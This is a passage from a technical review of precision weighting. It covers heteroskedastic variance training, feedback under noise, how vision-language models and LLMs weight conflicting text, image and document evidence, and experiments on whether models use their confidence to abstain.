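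Seitzer and colleagues fixed the problem by multiplying each example's loss by its predicted variance raised to a power *β*. They treat this multiplier as a constant during the update, so the network cannot lower its loss by changing it. When *β* is 0, the loss is unchanged, and when *β* is 1, the mean learns as it would from squared error. They recommend starting with 0.5, which divides each error by the standard deviation instead of the variance. In the example above, the pull is then 4/4 for the hard case and 0.1/0.1 for the easy case, so both count equally.

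With *β* at 0.5, the typical error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064 on the sliding task and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 on a simulated robot task. Accuracy also improved on most of 12 standard datasets, but plain squared error was still the best method, or statistically tied with the best, on all 12. A network may therefore have to give up some accuracy to estimate a variance.

### Where variance prediction stands now

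Seitzer and colleagues' fix is still in use. *Halo* (2026), a paper on forecasting, uses it to train networks and gives evidence that learning a variance can improve the forecasts. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) found that ordinary training made variance shrink irregularly on a standard robot-arm dataset. A measure of regularity rose from 0.16 to 0.58 with ten restarts, to 0.51 with much longer training, and to 0.95 with the fix, which also helped on the two other datasets tested.

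Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, doubt that the training problem is so general. In their experiments, many existing methods worked well if training continued until the predicted means had settled. They found a more serious problem in large networks, which can fit every training example almost perfectly, including its noise. This drives the predicted variances towards zero, as it does in predictive coding. If a network's typical error is 0.01 on its training data and 1 on new data, a variance learned from the training data is 10,000 times too small.

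To fix this, they learn the variance from examples the network has not trained on. They first train an ordinary network to predict the mean, then freeze it and fit a simple variance estimate to separate data. The estimate uses activity from the network's intermediate layers because the last layer may have lost the necessary information. Fog, for example, makes a distance harder to judge but need not change the average distance, so training a network to predict only the average does little to preserve information about fog.

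On eight molecular properties from a chemistry dataset, this method described the network's errors better than all five alternatives. On another, polarisability, it did worse than three of them. Jordahn and colleagues also applied it to large pretrained chemistry models without retraining them. These results support the second premise more strongly than any result from predictive coding networks, because they show that a large network can have a useful variance that changes with the input. They also suggest that predictive coding networks should estimate precision on held-out data, since they usually learn it from the same errors they are training to remove.

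### Feedback and feedforward signals under noise

A network could also handle unreliable input by changing the balance between feedback and feedforward signals. In *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) tested whether more feedback helps when images are noisy. They added predictive feedback to three image classifiers and trained all the connections on clean images. At each time step, each layer's new activity combined its previous activity, the input from below, a prediction from above and a correction for its own error in predicting the layer below.

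The researchers then froze the connections and optimised only the weights of these four terms, separately for each type and level of noise. The best weight for feedback rose with the noise, as precision weighting would suggest. But the best weight for the error correction, which carries information up from the input, also rose, so the change was not a simple shift from evidence to expectation. Noisier images benefited from more correction in both directions, mainly in place of the network's ordinary feedforward input and its memory of the previous step.

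In the deeper networks, feedback was most useful in the lower layers. Accuracy rose by about 6% on average for one network under the heaviest noise, and by more than 20% for another under the heaviest Gaussian noise. Part of these gains may come from tuning the weights on noisy images, since the feedforward networks had trained only on clean ones.

The networks did not adjust the weights themselves. An optimisation chose the weights using labelled images with a known kind and amount of noise, and each set of weights applied to all images in that condition, so the networks did not have to detect the noise. Alamia and colleagues suggest that an attention system could learn to adjust the weights from the input, but they did not build one.

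An earlier model of the visual cortex has the same limitation. *Predictive coding in area V4* (2016) simulated the recognition of partly hidden shapes, and its feedback kept a neuron's response more stable as more of the shape was hidden. This worked because the researchers raised the relevant variance by hand as the hidden area grew. When they left the variance unchanged, the response fell steeply.

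### Tests of abstention

None of the experiments on predictive coding networks described here tested abstention. Ofner et al., Qi et al., Alamia et al., Baskakovs et al., and Bindra and Panwar measured outcomes including accuracy, speed, noise recovery and forgetting.

Selective prediction already provides a suitable test. A network may skip some of the test questions, and researchers measure its accuracy on the rest. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 answers right. If it skips 20 questions at random, its accuracy should stay at about 80%, but if it skips the 20 it is most uncertain about and those are exactly its 20 mistakes, accuracy rises to 100%. *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, repeats this calculation for every possible share of skipped questions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that abstention can only be as good as the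 uncertainty estimate it relies on.

*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024) ran this test on a network outside predictive coding that passes variances from layer to layer. It gave the network, a digit classifier, 20,000 images, half of them letters, and scored it on classifying the digits correctly and abstaining on the letters. But the input variance was a fixed assumption, so the network did not have to learn how reliable each image was.

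The same test on a Gaussian filter network would need some care. At the output, Baskakovs and colleagues calculate precision from the predicted probability *q*, as 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)). A probability of 0.9 gives a precision of about 11, and a probability of 0.6 gives about 4.2. For probabilities above one half, ranking answers by this precision gives the same order as ranking by probability, so using the precision could not improve the choice of which questions to skip. Any improvement would have to come from the precisions at the network's inner levels.

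## Whether language and vision models weight sources by reliability

The third premise in the case for precision weighting is that language models weight their sources by reliability. Nobody designed them to do this. They learn to predict text, and many also learn to interpret images, so any such weighting would have to emerge from training.

### Reading a weight from an answer

Researchers can test whether a model weights sources by reliability much as Ernst and Banks tested people with sight and touch, by making two sources disagree, degrading one, and measuring how far the answer moves. Suppose a sentence puts a marker at 0.40 on a line and a picture shows it at 0.50. If the model answers 0.47, the picture has a weight of 0.7. If the model answers 0.42 after the picture is blurred, the picture's weight has fallen to 0.2.

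To judge whether a weight is right, researchers also need to know the model's errors with each source alone. If its answers are typically off by 0.02 with the picture alone and by 0.03 with the sentence alone, the picture should have a weight of about 0.69.

As with sight and touch, switching between sources can look like averaging them. A model that answers 0.50 on 70% of trials and 0.40 on the rest has the same average answer as one that always answers 0.47, but switching doesn't make its answers more precise.

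### Positions, lengths and distances

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran this kind of experiment on six vision-language models. Each model had to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blob that became wider and noisier over six levels. A sentence gave the position at one of six levels of precision, from an exact value to a range of 0.5. When the two sources conflicted, they differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

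All six models gave the image more weight when it was relatively more reliable, but they adjusted too little. Xie and Alanwar measured this with a slope, which is 1 if a model's weight changes as much as it should. A model with a slope of 0.43, for example, raises its weight by only about 0.17 when the ideal weight rises by 0.4. The slopes ranged from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

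Between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the midpoint of the stated interval. An average image weight of 0.3 therefore often meant the model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the others. These models respond to reliability, but they probably lose much of the precision that averaging would give.

In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had earlier tested nine models on BayesBench, a benchmark of four tasks. The models estimated the position of a marker, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came as text, an image, or both.

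In tasks like these, people pull their estimates towards the middle of the range they have seen, as if they were combining each observation with a prior. Ma and colleagues fitted the same rule to the models' answers to find how much weight each gave its prior. They then made five changes that should increase this weight:

- blurring every image by the same amount
- blurring the images more and more over the session
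- showing the model more of its earlier trials
- warning it that the data were noisy
- telling it the range of earlier values

The Bayesian Consistency Score adds 1 if the weight on the prior rises or stays the same and subtracts 1 if it falls. A model gets 0 if the weight exceeds 0.9, because the stimulus then has almost no influence on its response. The score ranges from −15 to 15 over three tasks.

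GPT-5 Mini had the highest total, about 12, but it combined text and images poorly. On the path task, its error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images, where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. If the two errors are unbiased and independent, the image should get only about 0.25% of the weight. GPT-5 Mini gave the image too much weight. Even a weight of 20% would make the combined error about four times the error from text alone.

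The consistency score misses this kind of failure because it counts only the direction of each change, so a tiny adjustment in the right direction scores as high as one of the correct size. Llama-4 Maverick, by contrast, had smaller errors than the best weighted average of its separate text and image answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model combines the sources in a more complex way than averaging.

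### Choosing between two answers

Many questions have no answer halfway between those the sources give. If a photograph shows a blue sky and a passage describes it as grey, the model has to choose one, and its weighting of the sources can only appear in the probability it gives each answer.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, built 2,765 conflicts between an image and a text passage from questions about scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. They blurred each image at six levels and replaced words in each passage at six levels, from none to all. They then tested four small open models on all 36 combinations for each conflict.

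Let *A* be the answer that the text supports and *B* the answer that the image supports. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of *A* over *B* as the prior odds multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is under *A* than under *B*. If the text and image are independent once the answer is known, the evidence splits into one factor for each. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

*s* = *T* + *I* + *s*₀.

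Here *s* is the logarithm of the final odds, *T* and *I* are the evidence from the text and the image, and *s*₀ is the logarithm of the prior odds. Positive values favour the text's answer, and zero means the two answers are equally likely.

All three terms on the right can be measured. Asking the question with neither source gives *s*₀, asking it with only the passage gives *T* + *s*₀, and asking it with only the image gives *I* + *s*₀. Subtracting *s*₀ from the last two gives *T* and *I*, the evidence from each source.

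Precision is already part of the evidence. With Gaussian noise, halving a signal's precision halves the evidence it provides for one value over another. An unbiased observer should therefore just add the terms. To allow for bias, Barua and colleagues gave each source a weight:

*s* = *w*₁*T* + *w*₂*I* + *s*₀.

Suppose a model slightly favours blue skies (*s*₀ = −1), the passage provides evidence of 3 for grey, and the photograph provides −2. These add up to 0, so each answer has a probability of 50%. A model that gives text a weight of 0.6 and images a weight of 1 gets 1.8 − 2 − 1 = −1.2, so it answers grey with a probability of 23%. If blurring reduces the photograph's evidence to −0.5, the total becomes 0.3 and the probability of grey rises to 57%, so the preferred answer changes even though the weights stay the same.

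The researchers fitted the two weights using conditions in which at most one source was degraded, then tested the rule on new examples with both sources degraded. The table compares this rule with two alternatives, following whichever source gave the surer answer on its own and adding the evidence with equal weights of 1. It shows *R*², the share of the variation in each model's preferences that each rule predicted.

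| Model | Follow the surer source | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Letting the effect of one source depend on the strength of the other improved *R*² by at most 0.001, so adding the two effects describes these models well. The original weights also predicted preferences almost as well as newly fitted ones under new kinds of degradation, in which the researchers blacked out parts of the image and made the passage less relevant.

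This is the best evidence for the third premise, because the rule predicted preferences in conditions the researchers had not used to fit it. But neither answer in a conflict counted as correct, so the experiment shows how the models resolve conflicts, not whether they resolve them well. It also takes each model's response to a single source as given, so a model that is far too confident in its reading of a blurred image could follow the rule perfectly and still be wrong.

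### Strong evidence or a biased weight

A model may follow text over an image because the text provides stronger evidence or because the model gives text too much weight. Ailin Deng and colleagues reported in 2025 that vision-language models have a "blind faith in text". Barua and colleagues found that, before any degradation, text provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image in every combination of model and dataset. This is unsurprising because a passage usually states the answer outright, while an image needs interpretation.

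Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight it gave images. On questions about scanned documents, text provided 1.44 times as much evidence as the image but got 0.66 times the weight, so it had 0.95 times the image's influence. On real-world scenes, text provided 2.88 times as much evidence and had 1.94 times the influence, so the model leaned towards the text even though it gave images more weight.

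Lowering the weight on text would help correct a model that relies on text too much, but it would make a model like Qwen3.5-4B, which already underuses text, rely on it even less.

Training can also lead a model to weight sources in ways that have little to do with their reliability. Xie and Alanwar tested programs that control a simulated robot arm using a camera and a written instruction. In one set of tasks, a single scene allowed ten goals, so only the instruction showed which one to pursue. In another, the arrangement of objects always identified the task. The researchers then replaced the instruction with one for a different task that was possible in the same scene. One program, OpenVLA-OFT, carried out the new instruction 97% of the time in the first set and at most 1% of the time in the second.

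The instructions were equally clear in both sets. The program had apparently learned to ignore them where they added nothing during training, whereas a program that weighted sources by precision would have kept using them because they were reliable. A second program, *π*₀.₅, completed the new task in 28% of the conflicts in the second set, the old one in 30%, and neither in 42%. Xie and Alanwar tried to find the cause by adding to every training image a coloured square that identified the task. The program never learned to use the square, probably because it could already follow the instructions.

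### Training knowledge as a prior

A model's training can act as a prior, with the prompt as the evidence. Xie and Alanwar tested this by showing models photographs of objects in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana, and asking for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object". Naming the object lowered the probability of reporting the colour in the image by 0.04 to 0.09. As the researchers faded the colour in the image, this effect grew relative to the remaining colour signal in five of the six models. Precision weighting predicts a change in this direction, but the researchers could not establish whether its size also matched the prediction.

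Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied the simplest prior a language model could have, which is how often each word appears in its training text. Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu and colleagues found that one direction in a model's final layer closely matches token frequency, and they measured how strongly each prediction points that way. They call this strength *λ*. The probability of a token is then proportional to

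(frequency)^*λ* × (support from the context).

If one word is 100 times as common as another, the prior favours it by a factor of 100 when *λ* is 1, by a factor of 10 when *λ* is 0.5, and not at all when *λ* is 0.

The researchers tracked *λ* through 200 Wikipedia passages and found that it began high and fell quickly as context accumulated. Shuffling the words kept it high, so the fall did not come from length alone. When they joined two unrelated articles, *λ* jumped at the join and fell again as the new topic became clear. A model with a fixed balance between prior and context would not show these changes.

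However, word frequency is a much cruder prior than a belief about a drug dose or a capital city. The experiment also varied how informative the context was, not whether it was true. A fluent document full of mistakes would probably lower *λ* just as a correct one would.

### When a document contradicts the model

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou tested how models treat a document that contradicts their own answers. They asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects including drug doses, sports records and news, first without a document and then with one in which they had sometimes altered the answer. Models adopted the document's answer less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their original answer. Depending on the subject, a rise of 10 percentage points in that probability reduced adoption by 1 to 4.5 points.

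The models also rejected extreme errors more often than smaller ones. For example, when the correct maximum dose of a drug was 30 milligrams, GPT-4o accepted an altered figure of 45 but not 300. This pattern is closer to causal inference than to plain precision weighting, which ignores the size of the gap between sources.

Even so, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer in 61% of cases where its own answer had been right and the document's was wrong. Claude Opus did so in 31%. Both followed the document in 90% of cases where only the document was right, so GPT-4o's greater reliance on documents brought no benefit in this test. Both models are now old, and current ones may have very different rates.

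Real searches usually return several documents, and some may repeat each other. Five independent reports are much stronger evidence than one report and four paraphrases of it. If one report provides evidence of 1 on the logarithmic scale, it raises a probability of 50% to 73%. Five independent reports of that strength would raise it to 99%, but one report and four paraphrases should raise it only to 73%.

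Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested this with 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web passages. In one experiment, every passage opposed the model's original answer, and the passages were either distinct or paraphrases of a single one. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

| Model | Distinct passages | Paraphrases of one passage |
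|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

If models treated copies as independent, that would explain why paraphrases worked as well as distinct passages, but not why they worked better. Part of the difference may come from the writing, since a GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct passages came from web pages, and automated judges rated three-quarters of all the web passages as weak. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct passages were more persuasive when there were one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

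Repetition had less effect when the model already had one passage on each side. The order of the passages also mattered a little. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the supporting evidence came first. Order would not affect the answers of a model that weighted passages only by reliability.

When asked which passage mattered most, Llama-3.1-70B usually named the wrong one. Naphade removed each passage in turn to find the one with the largest effect, and the model had named that passage 26% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 11% of the time, since each question had about nine passages.

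### Setting the balance during decoding

Some researchers try to correct a model's weighting during decoding, the step that turns its probabilities into a choice of token. Context-aware decoding, or CAD, compares the model's probabilities with and without the document and amplifies the difference. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, showed that CAD and several later methods use versions of one formula. For any two tokens, let *s*₀ be the log-odds without the document and *D* the change when the document is added. The methods choose according to

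*s* = *s*₀ + *τD*.

The number *τ* is a weight on the document's evidence, like the weights Barua and colleagues fitted. When *τ* is 0, the document has no effect. When it is 1, the model answers as it normally would with the document, and values above 1 amplify the document's influence.

Suppose a model assigns log-odds of 4 to Paris over Lyon as the capital of France, then receives a document that names Lyon. If the document changes the log-odds by −6 when *τ* is 1, the total is −2 and the model answers Lyon. When *τ* is 2, the document's effect doubles and the total is −8, so the model gives the wrong answer with more confidence. The model answers Paris only if *τ* is below two-thirds.

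CAD uses a fixed *τ* above 1. *AdaCAD* (2024) raises *τ* as the predictions with and without the document differ more. *CoCoA* (2025) adds measures of confidence to the calculation. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) first predicts whether there is a conflict and leaves decoding unchanged if there is none. All four methods are designed to strengthen the document's influence, which helps only if the document is right.

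Jiang and colleagues tested four methods of this kind on questions that each model could answer correctly without help, pairing each question with a wrong document. None of the methods kept the right answer more than 3.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, compares the probability of the most likely token with and without the document. It sets *τ* above 1 if the document makes the model more confident and below 1 otherwise. How far *τ* is from 1 depends on the size of the disagreement. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

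| Model | Wrong document: ordinary decoding | Wrong document: AdaCAD | Wrong document: adaptive routing | Right document, model wrong: ordinary decoding | Right document, model wrong: adaptive routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 4.5 | 3.3 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 75.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 91.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 15.8 | 89.5 | 85.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 17.0 | 86.5 | 84.3 |

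Comparing confidence helps, but the models still failed on at least two-thirds of the wrong documents. Comparing confidence also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions, a standard test with reliable documents, from 60% to 48%.

Wu and colleagues had tried a simpler comparison in *ClashEval*. They used the model's original answer whenever its tokens had a higher average probability than those of the answer it gave with the document. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Because the two sets of probabilities were not on the same scale, they then compared percentiles instead, which raised accuracy to 75.4%. However, the rate at which GPT-4o wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

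Pham Van and Tran (2026) explain in *Don't Pick a Winner* why the size of a disagreement between a model and a document doesn't show which is right. AdaCAD's measure of disagreement is symmetric, so swapping the two predictions leaves it unchanged. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B with wrong documents, AdaCAD's average adjustment was nearly the same whether the model knew the answer (0.375) or didn't (0.367). When the model was right and the document wrong, AdaCAD answered wrongly 70% of the time, compared with 20% for ordinary prompting, which abstained more often.

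They argue that a system needs separate evidence about each source and an estimate of how often documents are right in the setting where it will work. Their system asks the model six times what it knows about the facts in the document, and treats statements that recur as more reliable. A small trained classifier then estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct. The user supplies *π*, the expected share of correct documents, and the system multiplies the odds of any answer taken from the document by

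[*π* / (1 − *π*)] ÷ [*π*₀ / (1 − *π*₀)],

where *π*₀ is the share in the training data, 0.25. If such an answer starts with a probability of 0.6, it rises to 0.93 when *π* is 0.75 and falls to 0.33 when *π* is 0.1. The system abstains if no answer has a probability above one half. This is Chow's rule for a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

On that score, multiplied by 100, the system reached 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 35.0 and 27.5. These results come from the data Pham Van and Tran used for development. On legal questions about housing, the system scored 2.0 and ordinary prompting scored 11.4, because the Qwen model knew little about the subject and so had little to contribute when the system combined the two sources.

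### What the behaviour reveals about the mechanism

A system can weight sources correctly without calculating their precision, as Ernst and Banks pointed out for the brain. In a vision-language model, a blurred photograph could produce weaker activity in the layers that recognise objects, and so influence the answer less. Ma and colleagues describe their analysis as behavioural, and Barua and colleagues present their rule as an account of what the models compute, not how they compute it.

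The fitted weights in Barua and colleagues' rule are also constant for each model and dataset. Only the evidence changes from case to case, and the researchers measured it from the model's answers to each source alone. The rule's good fit therefore doesn't show whether the network has a precision signal.

To tell these apart, researchers have to change something inside the model. Liu and colleagues did this for word frequency. Reducing *λ* to 0.65 of its usual value while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved school mathematics problems raised its accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. Increasing *λ* lowered accuracy, as did changes of the same size in a random direction. Accuracy improved at the best setting in all nine models they tried, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two. This shows that the strength of one prior is an internal quantity that affects answers, but it is not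 an estimate of whether a document or an image is reliable.

In a comparable test for precision, researchers would look for an internal signal that tracks a source's reliability across blur, missing words and contradictions. They would then change that signal without changing the source, and check whether the source's influence changed.

Without such a signal, a model still has the probability of its answer, which carries some of the same information. Under the additive rule, the log-odds stay at their prior value if both sources are useless, and they can also end there if two strong sources contradict each other. If the prior is even, the probability is 50% in both cases, which gives the model reason to defer. But if the prior log-odds are 3, the probability is about 95% in both cases, and the model would look confident even though its sources were useless or contradictory.

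## Whether models use their own confidence to abstain

The fourth premise in the case for precision weighting is that models use their estimates of reliability when deciding whether to answer.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their own confidence to abstain. The researchers made models answer every question, then let them abstain, then altered one model's internal activity, and finally told the models how confident they had to be to answer. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and converted them to multiple choice, with one correct option and three wrong ones. Some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. For example, "Golden Gate" is an option in a question about who received an engineering award in 2010.

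### Two measures of confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it has to answer with a number from 1 to 4, the probability of the number it picks is one measure of its confidence. This probability is usually too high. A standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The constant is chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a separate set of questions.

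For GPT-4o, the constant was 4.1. If one option's score is 8.2 higher than each of the other three, its uncorrected probability is 99.9%. Dividing the scores by 4.1 reduces the lead to 2 and the probability to 71%. The correction doesn't change which option has the highest score, but it reduced the average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy from about 26 percentage points to 4.

The other measure, verbal confidence, comes from asking the model. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question and its own earlier answer, and asked it to choose one of ten descriptions, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Verbal confidence is often the only measure available to outsiders, because many companies don't release their models' output probabilities.

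AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.75 with output probabilities and only 0.55 with verbal confidence. Output probabilities also scored higher than verbal confidence in the other three models.

### Letting the model abstain

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. In the second phase, which added a fifth option for abstaining, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong, so it was right on 69.1% of those it answered.

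GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would skip in the second. The researchers compared confidence with three other possible explanations: how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how easily a search of Wikipedia found relevant text, and the wording and topic of the question. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. The researchers measured confidence before GPT-4o could abstain, so the option to abstain could not have influenced it.

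They described the decision with a threshold *t* and a width *w*. A model with confidence *p* abstains with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^((*p* − *t*)/*w*)).

For GPT-4o, the researchers estimate *t* at about 0.77 and *w* at about 0.20. With these values, the model would abstain on 70% of questions when its confidence was 0.6 and on 34% when it was 0.9. This is a gradual version of Chow's rule, which has a sharp cutoff. The threshold is only approximate, since the coefficients they list for confidence alone imply a value nearer 0.56.

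The prompt probably made GPT-4o more cautious. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions with the same prompt. Their conclusion that confidence guides abstention therefore applies to models that abstain reasonably often.

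### What the abstentions were worth

When GPT-4o had to answer all 1,000 questions, it answered 637 correctly and 363 incorrectly. With the option to abstain, it answered 300 correctly and 134 incorrectly. The option therefore removed 229 wrong answers, but also 337 right ones.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining scores 0. Answering every question scores 637 − 363*L* in total, and answering with the option to abstain scores 300 − 134*L*. The option to abstain gives the higher total when *L* is greater than 337/229, or about 1.5.

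This calculation assumes that correct answers are equally valuable, wrong answers are equally harmful, and the first phase shows how the model would have answered the questions it skipped. It also assumes no penalty for abstaining. If each abstention carried a penalty of 0.1, perhaps because someone had to look up the answer, the break-even point would rise to about 1.7.

The penalty for a wrong answer also has an upper threshold, 300/134 or about 2.2, above which the model would do better never to answer. The table gives the same calculation for all four models, per 1,000 questions.

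| Model | Abstained | Wrong answers removed | Right answers removed | Option beats always and never answering when a wrong answer costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 566 | 229 | 337 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 272 | 137 | 135 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 820 | 281 | 539 | 1.9 to 3.3 |
| Qwen 80B | 438 | 181 | 257 | 1.4 to 2.5 |

GPT-4o did use its confidence to abstain, but it gained little from this. It skipped 566 questions. Skipping that many at random would have removed about 205 wrong answers and 361 right ones, so using confidence removed only about 24 more wrong answers and kept about 24 more right ones. A threshold of 0.77 would make sense if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 3.3 times the reward for a right one. But with that penalty, GPT-4o should have skipped every question, because it was right on only 69.1% of those it chose to answer.

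### Altering confidence inside the model

The third phase is the most important for the fourth premise because the researchers changed a model's internal activity and measured the effect on its decisions. They used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity is open to inspection. They picked 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its correct answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred its correct answer only slightly. They subtracted the average activity on the second group from the average on the first to get a direction for high confidence. They then added this direction to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

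Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without any push. The strongest push towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

The push could have moved probability from the abstention option to the real answers, or it could have changed how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that the shift in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect and the change in policy for 26%.

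The 67% figure is less informative than it looks. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than the best real answer. The researchers measured the shift in confidence as the change in the gap between these two probabilities, which is very close to measuring the decision itself. The direction they added also came from questions that allowed abstaining, so it may have contained a tendency to choose the fifth option as well as an estimate of being right.

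The accuracy figures fit this interpretation. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered under the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 53.7% under the strongest push towards high confidence. If its answers were otherwise the same, it was right on about 51% of the extra questions it answered under the high-confidence push. The push greatly changed how many questions Gemma answered, but Gemma was only slightly more likely to be wrong on the questions it gave up first.

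### Telling the model how confident to be

In the last phase, the researchers gave the models a threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They prompted each model to estimate privately how likely it was to be right, answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise choose the fifth option. They described that option as asking a more knowledgeable model for advice, although no advice followed.

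All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they skipped. For GPT-4o, confidence and the instructed threshold affected abstention about equally.

But none of the models followed the instruction exactly. A model that is 80% confident should switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passes 80%. By the researchers' estimates, at that confidence DeepSeek was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was 76%, Qwen at 67%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%. For GPT-4o, this threshold was roughly 1.8 times its confidence minus 98, so at 60% confidence it would abstain half the time even when the threshold was only 10%. A developer who asked GPT-4o to answer whenever it was more than 50% sure would get far fewer answers than expected.

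The wording of the prompt also strongly affected how often Gemma abstained. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the paraphrase that produced the most abstention. This shows that Gemma can apply a threshold, but a user using the original prompt would have seen almost no sign of it.

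### Confidence that tracks commitment

Verbal confidence was barely better than chance at separating GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones. It still helped predict abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for output probabilities. The models therefore seem to act partly on a signal that has little to do with whether they are right.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed this up with eight models, four of which reason at length before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence before being told to choose between showing the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". On average, the AUROC of verbal confidence was 0.16 higher for predicting this choice than for predicting whether the answer was right. Output probabilities predicted the choice and correctness about equally well. The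 difference for verbal confidence was as large in the reasoning models as in the others.

A gap like this could arise even if verbal confidence were a poor estimate of correctness. For example, if a model abstains whenever its verbal confidence is below 0.7, verbal confidence predicts abstention perfectly, however badly it predicts correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that output probabilities could account for and examined the rest. In the four models that did not reason at length, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). If it had contained further evidence about the answer, it should have predicted both. This test assumes that output probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether its answer is correct, which is less plausible for reasoning models,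 whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of steps.

Gemma 4 31B's internal activity showed the same separation. A simple classifier used the activity from just after the model had answered, before any mention of abstaining, to predict whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar classifier predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two classifiers used directions in the activity that were nearly at right angles, so moving along one made almost no difference to the other.

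Kumaran then extracted a direction for verbal confidence from this earlier activity, removed the part it shared with output probabilities, and added the remainder while the model was deciding whether to abstain. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, probably because the model rarely abstained anyway. This is better causal evidence than the first steering experiment, because the direction came from a stage at which there was no abstention option to prefer, and it supports the claim that models act on an internal state resembling confidence. But this state is closer to a willingness to stand by an answer than to the estimate Chow's rule requires, which is the probability that the answer is right.

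### How this compares with precision weighting

Kumaran and colleagues describe abstention as a two-stage process in which the model forms a confidence, then compares it with a threshold. This partly resembles predictive coding. The width *w* is like the inverse of policy precision in active inference, since a smaller width means a sharper commitment to one action. Abstaining is also an action with its own score, as active inference requires.

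The resemblance does not extend to the processing before the first stage. The confidence in these experiments is confidence in a finished answer, not in a signal that changes a belief. The questions came with no documents or images, so the models had no outside sources to weight, and the researchers could not test whether an unreliable source lowered the model's confidence. They also did not look for units that compare a prediction with an input, or for a gain that multiplies the difference. They present the two stages as a description of the model's behavior and make no claim about how the network produces it.

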